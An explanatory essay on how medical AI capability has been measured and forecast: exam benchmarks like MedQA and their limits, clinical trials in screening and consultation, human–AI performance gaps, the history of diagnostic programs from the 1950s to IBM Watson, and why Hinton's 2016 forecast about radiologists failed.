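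The growth rate still depends on the measure used. From September 2020 to December 2024, accuracy rose 2.6-fold, or one doubling about every three years. In that time, the share of wrong answers halved every 12 months, and the odds of a correct answer doubled every nine months.

Correcting for lucky guesses changes the rate again. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses at random among four options on the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. By this formula, the 2020 system knew about 16% of the answers and o1 about 95%. With this correction, the odds of knowing an answer doubled every seven and a half months.

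None of these rates is the single correct one. Odds that double at regular intervals correspond to capability that rises in a straight line under the Epoch index's formula.

There are also only five data points up to the peak, and the rate of improvement between neighbouring points varied fivefold. Some of the gains, though real, came from doing more work on each question rather than from a better model. Flan-PaLM scored 60.3% with one answer per question and 67.6% when the researchers had it write 11 explanations and took the most common answer. Web search raised Med-Gemini's score from 87.2% to 91.1%.

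The four-option format also makes the questions somewhat easier. Jin and colleagues deleted one wrong option from each American question, and Flan-PaLM scored 62.0% on a five-option version.

### Where the exam runs out

Errors in the answer key limit how high a model can score on MedQA. Google's researchers had clinicians relabel the questions and found that 2.9% probably had wrong official answers. A model that answered every question correctly would be marked wrong on those, so it would score about 97.1%, or odds of 33 to 1. That is only a fifth higher than o1's odds.

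If the odds had kept doubling every nine months, they would have reached about 80 by February 2026, an accuracy of 98.8%. Even a model that answered every question correctly would have scored lower than that against that answer key. So neither the steep line before December 2024 nor the flat line after it shows whether medical knowledge in AI systems has since stopped growing or continued to grow at the same rate.

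Differences between the top scores are also within the margin of error. Vals AI drew 2,000 questions from the collection, so chance alone could move a score of 96.5% by about 0.8 points in either direction. Vals AI cannot rule out that the models were trained on the questions, because the collection has been public since 2020.

Vals AI also inserted racial stereotypes into the questions without changing the correct answers. One altered question described a 71-year-old Black woman as hostile or defensive about her care. One model chose a vitamin D test, citing cultural dietary preferences, when the correct answer was a liver enzyme test. The highest scorer, o1, was one of two models that did significantly worse for every racial group tested, so a model with a near-perfect score can still have a weakness that would matter in a clinic.

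### Tests closer to a consultation

Researchers have built harder tests, but exam questions are still common. Even *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests for language models, includes the American MedQA questions.

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 5,000 health conversations in which they write their own replies rather than choose from listed answers. A group of 262 physicians wrote the scoring criteria. A reply earns points for what it should contain, such as advice to seek emergency care, and loses them for harmful or misleading content. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 16%, GPT-4o 32% and o3 60%. On a harder subset of the conversations, the best model at the time scored 32%.

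Difficult published cases test diagnosis more directly. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The system or doctor received a short summary and had to ask for further history and tests before naming a disease. A Microsoft system built on o3 diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly, compared with an average of 20% for generalist physicians.

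The gap is probably smaller in ordinary practice. The journal prints these cases because they are unusual, and the doctors had to work without colleagues, reference books or search engines. The result still suggests that language models can do well without multiple-choice answers to pick from.

Both tests are too new to show a ten-year trend. They can show that later models do better than earlier ones, but most of the decade's systems could not have taken either test.

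### Trials in screening

The strongest evidence that medical AI helps in practice comes from randomised trials, which assign the AI by chance. The largest is the Swedish MASAI trial, according to *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, an essay by the cardiologist Eric Topol (2026). It compared radiologists with and without AI in the screening of more than 100,000 women. Radiologists working with AI detected about 30% more breast cancers and 25% more invasive tumours.

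In the MASAI trial, software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score. One radiologist read most of these scans, and two read those with the highest scores. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. Radiologists found more cancers in the AI group while doing less reading.

Computer-aided mammography raised hopes in the 1990s before anyone knew how well it would work in routine use. Finding more cancers does not by itself show that patients benefit, because some small tumours would never have caused harm. A better test is how many cancers are diagnosed between screening rounds, since these include tumours that screening missed. In the MASAI trial, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, there were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result does show that AI saved radiologists time without causing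 many more tumours to be missed.

Colonoscopy has far more trials. Topol cites 40 randomised trials in gastroenterology of software that highlights suspicious tissue on the video. Overall, the software increased the detection of polyps and adenomas, growths that can become cancer, by more than 20%. This is good evidence for an average effect, but it doesn't show whether the software of 2025 does better than the software of 2019, because the result combines trials from different years.

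### Trials of conversation and advice

Early evidence on conversational diagnosis came from a study of Google's AMIE, a language model adapted for medical interviews, which used patient actors and about 150 case scenarios. AMIE did better than clinicians on 30 of 32 measures, but Topol, who reports the result, says the study does not represent real medical practice. The participants communicated by text chat, which suits a language model better than it suits most doctors.

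Other studies tested AI in clinics. Topol describes a randomised trial in 15 primary care clinics in Nairobi, with nearly 40,000 patient visits, where clinicians who used an AI consultation tool made fewer errors of diagnosis and treatment. Another, in medical centres on four continents, found advantages for AI in diagnosing seven major eye diseases and managing patients. These results are stronger evidence than exam scores because the AI helped in ordinary care, but fewer errors by clinicians do not prove that patients' health improved.

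These trials cannot yet show a trend. Estimating a growth rate takes at least two measurements of the same outcome, and checking whether the rate is constant takes at least three. Nobody has repeated the Nairobi trial with successive generations of models, and MASAI measured a different outcome in a different group of patients.

Trials also lag behind the technology. The MASAI trial began enrolling women in 2021 and reported on cancers diagnosed between screening rounds in 2026, by which time its software was about five years old. At a doubling time of four months, that is 15 doublings. Forecasters can therefore learn a lot from trials about systems that companies have already replaced, but they have no trial results for the latest models.

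### When the system alone does better than its user

Better models do not always improve doctors' diagnoses. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases using their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. The group with GPT-4 scored 76% and the group without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points above the group without it, so the physicians who had the model missed most of the benefit it could have given them.

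The gap between how models perform alone and how people perform with them was even wider for the public. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what condition might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. The language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that used whatever methods they normally would.

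A more accurate model may help its users only a little. If the model is right 95% of the time and its users succeed 34.5% of the time, their success rate is about 36% of the model's. If that ratio stayed the same, a perfect model would raise users' success rate only to about 36%. Larger gains would have to come from better conversations, for instance with a model that prompts people for symptoms they have left out.

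The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones may well produce better questions. In 2026, Topol still found no objective data on whether direct access to AI was helping or harming patients, and thought language models were not ready for broad medical use.

People can also trust a system too much. Knowable Magazine describes a study in which even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately after seeing incorrect AI predictions. It also gives the example of a hypothetical tool that detects 95% of lung nodules, when radiologists detect 90%. If the tool's misses were independent of the radiologist's, the two together could detect 99.5%. But the radiologist would have to recognise which of the tool's answers were wrong, and one who accepted them all would detect only 95%.

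In RADAR's reader study, AI assistance raised doctors' performance, and in some tests junior radiologists with AI had higher sensitivity than senior ones. Xiao Wenbo, who heads the radiology department at the Zhejiang hospital, told 新智元 that the improvement disappears without the AI. She wants doctors to judge each scan before consulting the AI, so they keep learning. This would probably reduce the time saved in the study.

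### Why the number of devices is a separate question

By early 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. These figures measure the supply of products that companies have developed and taken through the regulator.

The number of devices can grow exponentially while their ability stays the same. If 20 companies each sell a tool that detects the same kind of brain haemorrhage equally well, the count rises by 20 but medicine gains only one capability. Similarly, the magazine's chart projects exponential growth in the American market for AI in medical imaging to the end of the decade, but it shows spending rather than how well the products read scans.

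Medical AI can also become more capable without an increase in the number of cleared devices. For example, a company could replace 50 single-disease tools with one general model. RADAR covers 146 conditions, but it isn't counted because it is a research model.

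## What was promised for computers in medicine before, and what came of it?

Since the late 1950s, doctors and engineers have forecast that computers would take over diagnosis. Some of the systems they built could not do the task, others did it in tests but not in hospitals, and at least one did well in its test but never entered routine use. A few worked so well that people stopped thinking of them as computer diagnosis, and a base rate of success that leaves them out is too low.

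### Blood diseases on an IBM 704

In the late 1950s, physicians at Cornell Medical School and Mount Sinai Hospital worked with IBM engineers on a machine that would calculate every diagnosis in haematology, the medicine of blood diseases. Greene and Lea (2019), in *Digital Futures Past*, trace the idea to a British doctor's slide rule, on which cardboard strips for symptoms and signs lined up to list possible diseases. The team replaced the strips with punched cards that recorded each patient's history, examination, blood smear and bone marrow biopsy. They soon moved to a digital computer, the IBM 704.

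At IBM's first medical symposium, in 1959, the Cornell haematologist B. J. Davis claimed that computers could diagnose disease from raw data instead of textbooks. An IBM 704 computer had grouped symptoms and signs into clusters, and the resulting diagnoses largely matched those in textbooks. Davis and his colleagues expected machines to revise their own tables of disease as new cases came in, perhaps more accurately than physicians could. Another Cornell team, under the psychiatrist Keeve Brodman, tested a diagnostic system on nearly 6,000 outpatients. By 1959, Brodman believed that interpreting symptoms correctly could be a wholly logical process, defined completely enough for a machine to carry out.

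By 1969, the haematology team had conceded that the most machine learning could promise was an algorithm for blood diseases that matched existing textbooks. Matching the textbooks had been an encouraging start in 1959. Haematology was also a relatively easy field, because doctors can set out its diagnoses as a branching series of questions.

A team led by the inventor Vladimir Zworykin had trouble with the data. Researchers and clinicians reported cases in their own ways, so the medical literature lacked the uniform facts a computer needed. Experts also disagreed about the correct diagnosis, which made it hard to tell when a computer was right.

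Zworykin's forecasts were fairly modest. In 1964 he described electronic memories as supplements to a physician's memory, and he called it a misconception that his group wanted to replace doctors. He also looked much further ahead than most. *Electronics and Health Care Revisited* (Ackerman, 2000) describes a 1962 paper in which Zworykin imagined a visit to a family physician in 2012. Counting every enthusiast of the 1960s as having promised to replace doctors soon makes the record look worse than it was.

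### The Massachusetts General Hospital project

In 1960, IBM's Emanuel Piore argued that a network of electronic hospital records would soon link doctors and patients across the United States. The most ambitious attempt to build part of this network began in 1962 at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, with the computer firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), the National Institutes of Health and the American Hospital Association. Jordan Baruch of BBN designed a system in which terminals throughout the hospital dialled into one mainframe across the river in Cambridge.

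The system broke down under the strain of patient care, and the records were sometimes unavailable for hours. G. Octo Barnett, a physician and computer scientist who joined the hospital's side of the project in 1964, later wrote that the programs had worked only in a "hothouse atmosphere". They ran for days or weeks alongside the hospital's usual procedures, and the research staff had to operate them. In 1968 he called the fully automated hospital "as much a mirage today as it was ten years ago".

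The partners then called off the project. Barnett blamed the technology and a lack of understanding between physicians and engineers and between hospitals and computer firms. BBN, however, considered its demonstration of an online network a success, and the demonstration helped the firm win work on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

Hospitals later adopted computers piecemeal, with more success in billing, admissions and laboratories than in patients' written records. Electronic records overtook paper in American health care only in recent years, and Greene and Lea wrote in 2019 that widespread exchange of data between systems was still elusive. Piore predicted the direction correctly, but the change took roughly half a century longer than "soon" implied.

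### A forecast for the year 2000

William Schwartz, a physician at Tufts University, made the best-known forecast with a target date. In *Medicine and the Computer*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Schwartz (1970) wrote that computing would probably have its main effects by "augmenting and, in some cases, largely replacing the intellectual functions of the physician". He expected computers to have an entirely new role in medicine by 2000.

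Schwartz also thought about what doctors would do instead. He hoped that medical schools would turn towards the social and psychological side of care and attract students interested in the behavioural and information sciences (Szolovits, 2019, *AI for the M.D*). Nineteen years after Schwartz's deadline, Peter Szolovits, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), judged that the smart medical technologies Schwartz had imagined were still mostly a dream.

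In 1976, Maxmen made a bolder forecast. According to *On the Prospects for a (Deep) Learning Health Care System* (2018), he predicted that AI would bring a "post-physician era" in the 21st century, with paramedics and computers providing health care. This has not come true, but it has not strictly failed either, because the century is not over. Schwartz worded his forecast more carefully, with "probably" and "in some cases", and it can be judged because he gave a date.

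### MYCIN and its rules

By the early 1970s, most researchers had concluded that a program could match experts only by imitating them. They built "expert systems", which applied knowledge drawn from specialists. One of the best known, Stanford University's MYCIN, recommended antibiotics for serious infections.

MYCIN was a rule-based system. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits, 1987) explains how such a program applies if-then rules. The first rule might be that if the patient has an organism that needs treatment, the program should find the best treatment. To decide whether the "if" part is true, the program looks for other rules that bear on whether a harmful organism is present. Those rules may depend on further rules, and so on down to facts about the patient. The program accepts a conclusion when the conclusion's numerical score passes a threshold.

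In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection around the brain, chosen by a physician who did not know how MYCIN worked. MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

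| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases in which most specialists accepted the treatment, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 |
| Average of five Stanford specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 |

MYCIN also never failed to cover a treatable organism, while the student failed to do so three times. But MYCIN beat the highest-rated specialist by only two ratings out of 80, so the test shows only that it was about as good as the specialists.

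The ratings were low for everyone because the evaluators disagreed with each other. In one case, MYCIN and four evaluators prescribed penicillin, but the other four evaluators wanted to add a second drug and rated penicillin alone unacceptable.

The test was unusually fair, but it used written cases, for which people had already examined the patients and gathered the results. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) had reported that MYCIN was running in a research setting and needed further evaluation before routine use. Three years later, Yu and colleagues still had open questions about whether doctors would accept it, how it would affect patients, what it would cost and what the legal consequences would be, and MYCIN never entered routine use.

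Researchers struggled to extend rule-based systems to more of medicine. Each rule can change the results of others, even when they look independent, so whoever writes them has to anticipate how every rule will interact with every other. A hundred rules form 4,950 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits report that new knowledge often interfered with old knowledge in unexpected ways that were hard to repair. The rules also recorded what experts did but not why, so the program had no overall strategy for resolving conflicts between them.

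The same technique worked well outside medicine, for instance in finding faults on telephone lines and planning maintenance at power stations. Those tasks were narrower, and missing a fault on a telephone line does less harm than missing a diagnosis in a seriously ill patient.

### INTERNIST-1 and its disease profiles

The University of Pittsburgh's INTERNIST-1 was far more ambitious, since it aimed to cover all of internal medicine. Compiling its knowledge took 15 person-years, according to *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982). The system held profiles of more than 500 diseases, drawing on about 3,550 possible findings such as symptoms and laboratory results.

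The program scored each possible disease. It added points for findings the disease would explain, with more points for findings that suggested the disease more strongly. It subtracted points for expected findings the patient didn't have, with larger deductions for findings more common among patients with the disease. It also subtracted points for findings the disease wouldn't explain, with larger deductions for more important findings.

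| Rating | Finding explained | Expected finding absent | Finding unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | | |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver, a history of alcoholism adds 10 points, jaundice adds 4 and spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin add 10, for a total of 24. Most patients with the disease have a fever, so not having one subtracts 15 points. If the patient also has an unexplained finding of medium importance, that subtracts another 10 and the score falls to −1.

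A disease's score mattered only in comparison with its rivals' scores. INTERNIST-1 treated two diseases as rivals if together they explained no more findings than one of them did alone. Otherwise, the patient might have both. If the leading disease was at least 90 points ahead of its nearest rival, or had no rivals left, the program settled on it. If the lead was smaller, the program asked for more information. After settling on a disease, it set aside the findings that disease explained and started again on the rest.

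Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. The patients had 43 major diagnoses between them. The program got 25 right, including those it offered only tentatively. The doctors who had treated the patients got 28 right, and the experts who discussed the cases for the journal got 35. The program named 11 diseases that the patients did not have, and each group of doctors named 13.

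That result is remarkable for such simple arithmetic, but the selection of cases helped. Miller and colleagues reviewed 42 cases and excluded the 23 in which a major diagnosis was missing from the program's knowledge base. This was reasonable for a test of the program's reasoning, but a hospital could not have known in advance which patients to exclude. The researchers concluded that INTERNIST-1 was not reliable enough for clinical use.

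The program's most common error was to attribute a finding to the wrong cause. In one case, it diagnosed a brain disorder caused by liver failure and counted the patient's low potassium as explained by that diagnosis. Low potassium can help bring on that disorder, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. But its profile of the disorder did not distinguish causes from effects.

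The profiles also could not represent the order in which symptoms appeared, and they represented anatomy and severity poorly. INTERNIST-1 once diagnosed a liver tumour in a patient with pancreatitis because it could not determine which organ was pressing on the stomach. It also counted related findings twice. For example, it gave full points for a certain liver pigment in the blood and again for the same pigment in the urine, although patients with the first finding usually have the second.

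These weaknesses matter more as a program covers more diseases, because patients can have several at once. Five hundred diseases form almost 125,000 pairs, and INTERNIST-1 had about 2,600 links between diseases. The diseases in most pairs presumably do not affect each other, but a program that matches findings to separate profiles cannot detect when another disease or earlier treatment has changed a disease's signs.

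### The forecast renewed

In 1987, Schwartz revisited his forecast for 2000 with two MIT researchers, Szolovits and Ramesh Patil. They acknowledged that doctors had been hearing for several decades that computers would soon help with difficult diagnoses, but that few programs, if any, had an active role as consultants.

Researchers thought the main weakness of earlier systems was that they lacked knowledge of how diseases cause their signs. Newer experimental programs linked findings in chains of cause and effect. Such a program could detect, for example, that a patient had not lost enough blood to explain severe anaemia, and then check for other bleeding or a laboratory error. This solved some of INTERNIST-1's problems but required far more computation. Exploring every case in full was too slow even for the fast computers of the time, so researchers had programs use shallow reasoning first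 and deeper reasoning only if that failed.

They now wrote that, with continued research, it "still seems possible" that a range of programs would greatly assist physicians by 2000, but they thought this highly unlikely to happen much earlier. In the 1970 article, Schwartz had expected computers to largely replace some of a physician's intellectual functions. They now forecast only assistance.

In *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994) tested Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, four programs that doctors could already buy. QMR grew out of INTERNIST-1, whose history Miller (2010) describes in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*. Ten expert clinicians summarized 105 difficult cases from real patients, and each program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses.

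The programs' proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71%. On average, only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses a program listed were relevant, and the programs suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses on the experts' own lists. If 30% of a list of 20 diseases were relevant, a doctor would have to dismiss 14. But the programs also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but considered relevant. Berner and colleagues therefore recommended the programs to physicians who could pick out the useful suggestions and ignore the rest.

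So a range of programs was on sale six years before the deadline. The test could not show whether they greatly assisted anyone, because it measured the programs' lists, not the diagnoses doctors made after reading them. The results also cannot be compared with INTERNIST-1's 25 out of 43 to measure progress since 1982, because the cases and scoring were different.

### Computer-aided mammography

Researchers had worked on reading mammograms by computer since at least 1966, the year of a conference paper on the subject that Schwartz cited in 1970. By the 1990s they had software that marked suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. In trials, radiologists with the software were more accurate than those without it.

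Radiologists adopted the technology quickly. According to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, the FDA approved it in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began paying for it in 2001. Radiologists received $7 more for a screening mammogram if they used it. By 2010, they were using it on about 74% of the country's mammograms.

The results in ordinary clinics were much worse than in the trials. One study examined 430,000 mammograms from 200,000 women at 43 community clinics between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors carried out 20% more biopsies but found no more cancers than before. The clinics chose whether to adopt it, so other differences between them may have affected the result. But several other large clinical studies had similar findings.

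Adding a second radiologist worked better than adding the software. In a comparison of ten trials of computer aids with 17 studies of double reading, doctors using the software did not detect more cancers, and they called back 10% more patients for further tests. With a second reader, doctors detected more cancers and called back slightly fewer patients.

Part of the explanation may be that doctors relied too much on the marks. In 2004, researchers asked 20 screening specialists to read mammograms with the software and a separate group to read the same films without it. The specialists with the software found barely half of the cancers, and the others found 68%. The gap was largest for cancers that the software had missed, which suggests that many doctors were reassured when they saw no mark. Some of the gap may reflect differences in skill between the two groups.

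Laboratory tests may also be a poor guide to a radiologist's accuracy in practice. A study of 27 mammogram readers found essentially no correlation between their accuracy on a standard set of test images and their accuracy on real screening films. If that is typical, software that helps radiologists in a trial on test images may not help them in a clinic.

Medicare stopped paying extra for the software in 2018. According to Scientific American's *Rise of Robot Radiologists*, the episode left many physicians doubtful about computer-aided diagnosis in general.

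### IBM Watson for Oncology

IBM returned to medicine after its Watson system beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The company developed Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and promoted it as a way to bring expert cancer advice to other hospitals. The program used a patient's details to rank possible treatments. Doctors in New York trained it partly on hypothetical patients, so it learned the doctors' preferences more than which treatments had worked.

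Researchers mostly tested IBM's Watson for Oncology by checking how often it agreed with a hospital's own specialists. At one Indian hospital, they agreed in about nine in ten breast cancer cases. Agreement does not show that patients do better, and a system that matches the specialists adds little where they are already available. In 2018, the news outlet STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations by the system. By then, MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had ended a separate Watson project that cost about $62 million and was never used with patients. In 2022, IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business.

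### Failures by cause, and the successes people forget

Several early programs succeeded. Schwartz's 1970 article cited work on computer analysis of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Greene and Lea count automated electrocardiogram readings among the greatest successes of 1960s diagnostic computing, and add that people no longer think of them as computer diagnosis. By 1987, rule-based programs were also helping interpret lung-function tests and the results of electrophoresis (a laboratory method that separates proteins).

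In these cases the task was narrow and the data came from an instrument, so no one had to translate a patient's story into a program's vocabulary, as INTERNIST-1 required. Instrument data alone did not guarantee success, since mammography software also worked on images from a machine.

The table sorts the main episodes by what went wrong. Some could go in more than one category.

| Outcome | Episode | Main evidence | Doubt about the category |
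|---|---|---|---|
| Method could not do the task | Cornell and IBM, 1959–1969 | Only matched textbooks, in one fairly easy field | Poor data also held it back |
| Method could not do the task | INTERNIST-1, 1982 | Confused causes with effects and could not follow an illness over time | Came close to hospital doctors on selected cases |
| Method could not do the task | Four commercial programs, 1994 | Most suggestions were irrelevant | Added useful ideas that experts had missed |
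| Method could not do the task | Watson for Oncology, 2010s | Reports of unsafe advice | Often agreed with specialists, and some hospitals used it |
| Worked in tests but not in clinics | Massachusetts General Hospital, 1962–1968 | Broke down under the strain of patient care | Electronic records succeeded decades later |
| Worked in tests but not in clinics | Computer-aided mammography, from 1998 | More biopsies but no more cancers found | Doctors' reliance on it may explain part of the failure |
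| Worked but was not adopted | MYCIN, 1979 | Rated as highly as specialists | No one had shown that it worked on a ward |
| Worked and was adopted | Electrocardiogram readings, from the 1960s | Became routine | None about its use, but the task is narrow |
| Worked and was adopted | Lung-function and electrophoresis programs, by 1987 | In practical use | Only a few limited clinical situations |

MYCIN is the only one of these systems that may have worked but was not adopted, so doctors' reluctance to use good technology explains little of this record. In mammography, doctors widely adopted the software before anyone knew whether it helped in ordinary practice.

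Without the last two rows, the success rate is zero out of seven. If electrocardiograms, lung-function tests and electrophoresis are counted as three separate successes, it is three out of ten. Neither figure is a proper estimate, because historians and journalists choose which systems to write about. They tend to overlook successes that have become ordinary, which would make the rate too low, and small projects that failed quietly, which would make it too high.

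Whether the successes count also depends on the reference class. They count in estimating how often a program has taken over a defined medical task. But if the question is how often computers have taken over a physician's general diagnostic work by a forecast date, a program that reads electrocardiograms does not count, and Schwartz's forecast for 2000 is a clear miss.

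## Why did the forecast that AI would replace radiologists fail?

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks, would do better than radiologists within five years. Later accounts often omit what he said next, which The New Republic quotes: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

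So the forecast had two deadlines, 2021 and 2026. The later date did not trouble him because he assumed that the "plenty" of existing radiologists could cover the work until machines took over.

### A prediction and a piece of advice

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, found the argument compelling. He recalls no pushback from Rich Sutton or Yoshua Bengio, two other prominent AI researchers who were on stage with Hinton.

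Gans now separates Hinton's prediction, that AI would perform the diagnostic task without human help, from his prescription, that medical schools and hospitals should stop training radiologists. Only the prediction lay within Hinton's expertise. The prescription also depended on a claim about jobs, that radiologists would have little left to do once a machine read scans better than they did. Hinton came close to stating this claim when he compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down.

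The physicians Obermeyer and Emanuel (2016) made a similar forecast in *Predicting the Future*. They wrote that machine learning would "displace much of the work of radiologists and anatomical pathologists" in "years, not decades". Their forecast was more careful than Hinton's, since these doctors could lose much of their work without losing their jobs, but they gave no date by which it could be checked.

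Andrew Ng, who founded Google's deep-learning project, told The Economist that a highly trained radiologist might be more likely to be replaced than an executive assistant (Applied Radiology, *Rest assured, you are safe from artificial intelligence*). When his Stanford team released the pneumonia detector CheXNet in 2017, he asked on Twitter whether radiologists should worry about their jobs. Six months later, his team's model for bone X-rays did worse than the best radiologist on the elbow, forearm, hand, humerus and shoulder. A Caltech biologist pointed out the contradiction (Synced (2018)).

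Doctors took these statements seriously. In December 2017, Ng published a letter from a doctor three years into radiology training who asked whether to quit, according to Axios' *Should this radiology student quit school?* (2017).

Some people at the time forecast that AI would not replace radiologists. In June 2018, The Economist's *AI, radiology and the future of work* argued that AI would remain narrow, that radiologists do much besides analysing images, that cheaper scans would increase demand, and that tightly regulated fields adopt technology slowly. The article told trainees that it was probably safe to carry on.

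### What happened to radiologists

The health economist Christoph Herpfer says in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. Growth was much faster at the Mayo Clinic, which had around 260 radiologists in 2016 and over 400 in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. The Mayo Clinic is a leading medical centre and one of the heaviest users of AI in radiology, with more than 250 models. Its figures show that AI use and radiologist numbers can grow together, but they are weak evidence about the average hospital.

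US training programmes offered 1,478 posts in diagnostic and interventional radiology in 2026, 5% more than the year before, although fewer people applied (Radiology Business, *Match Day 2026*, 2026). Of these posts, 1,241 were in diagnostic radiology, whose doctors mainly read scans (RT Medical, *U.S. Radiology Training Programs Offer More Positions Than Ever*).

Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports 7,469 active job advertisements in May 2026, from the recruiting platform RadBoard. Of these, 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days.

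Estimates of radiologists' pay vary by source. Medscape, a medical news website, surveyed 5,916 full-time physicians and estimated radiologists' average income at $571,000 for 2025, the third-highest of 29 specialties. Its previous report first gave $520,000 and second place, figures that several articles about Hinton repeat. Medscape later corrected them to $526,000 and third place, as Radiology Business' *Medscape drops radiology to 3rd highest paid specialty* explains. RadBoard's figure of $672,000 is higher because it averages the maximum salaries in job advertisements, not what radiologists earn.

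| Part of the forecast | Result after five years | Result after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AI will read scans better than radiologists | Right for some single findings in tests, wrong for reading as a whole | Right for many abdominal conditions in one test, unproven for the rest |
| Radiologists' jobs will disappear | Wrong | Wrong |
| Stop training radiologists, because there are plenty | Wrong | Wrong, since hospitals are short of them |

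Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have done harm even if the technology had arrived only a few years later than he predicted. Radiologists train for at least five years after medical school, so if programmes had admitted nobody from 2017, no new radiologists would have finished from 2022 onwards, in the middle of a shortage.

The forecast put some people off radiology, but probably too few to explain the shortage. The New Republic's author, a doctor training in radiology, knows at least a few who chose other careers because of it. But in 2026 programmes filled 148 of their 156 first-year diagnostic posts and 66 of 70 first-year interventional posts, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. If the other posts filled at similar rates, the number of posts limited the supply of radiologists more than any lack of applicants did.

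### Accuracy at other hospitals

Works in Progress reports that a tool's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on data from hospitals other than those where it was developed. If a tool found 90 of every 100 cases at its home hospital but only 70 elsewhere, it would miss 30 cases instead of 10.

These drops occur partly because hospitals use slightly different equipment and record their data differently, so a model can come to depend on features specific to one hospital. Developers also tend to leave out blurred images and uncertain diagnoses, so the training data over-represents easy cases. One radiologist described a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding because of the bright streaks they leave in the image.

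Regulators often saw little evidence from other hospitals. Among the 2024 models whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from a single hospital.

A drop of twenty points is the upper end of the range. The abdominal model DAMO RADAR lost only about 0.02 of AUC at outside centres in 2026. But for much of the decade, hospitals could not rely on a tool's published accuracy and had to test the tool on their own patients before using it.

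This counts against the capability forecast as well as the jobs forecast, because a system that outperforms doctors on one hospital's images may not outperform them in general. Obermeyer and Emanuel had already warned in 2016 that results could look too good unless researchers tested models on truly independent data. In the same article, they expected machines to exceed human accuracy "soon".

### One finding at a time

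Most of the tools looked for a single finding in a single type of image, such as lung nodules on a chest CT. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. About 60% of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of the scans that Americans have.

Langlotz (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?*, cites a catalogue of nearly 20,000 terms for disorders and imaging observations. Even 250 AI tools, each covering a different term, would cover just over 1% of that list. They would cover a much larger share of patients, because developers choose common conditions. But a hospital that lets software read scans alone needs to know that the software will not miss a rare disease it was not designed to detect.

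John Mongan, a radiologist and AI expert at the University of California, San Francisco, told The Pennsylvania Gazette (*Premature Autopsy*) that the forecasters understood computer vision but not radiology. Their algorithms could pick a label for a picture from a short list, such as dog or sailboat, but a scan has no short list of possible answers.

Broad models such as RADAR weaken this explanation only from 2026 onwards, because hospitals had no such model to buy in the previous ten years.

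### Approval, payment and insurance

The FDA requires more evidence for software that works alone than for software that assists a physician. A company selling an assistive tool must show that the tool performs as well as those already on the market. For an autonomous tool, the company must also show that the software will reject any scan it cannot handle, such as a blurred image or one from an unusual scanner. Retraining an approved model requires a new approval, so products tend to lag behind the best models.

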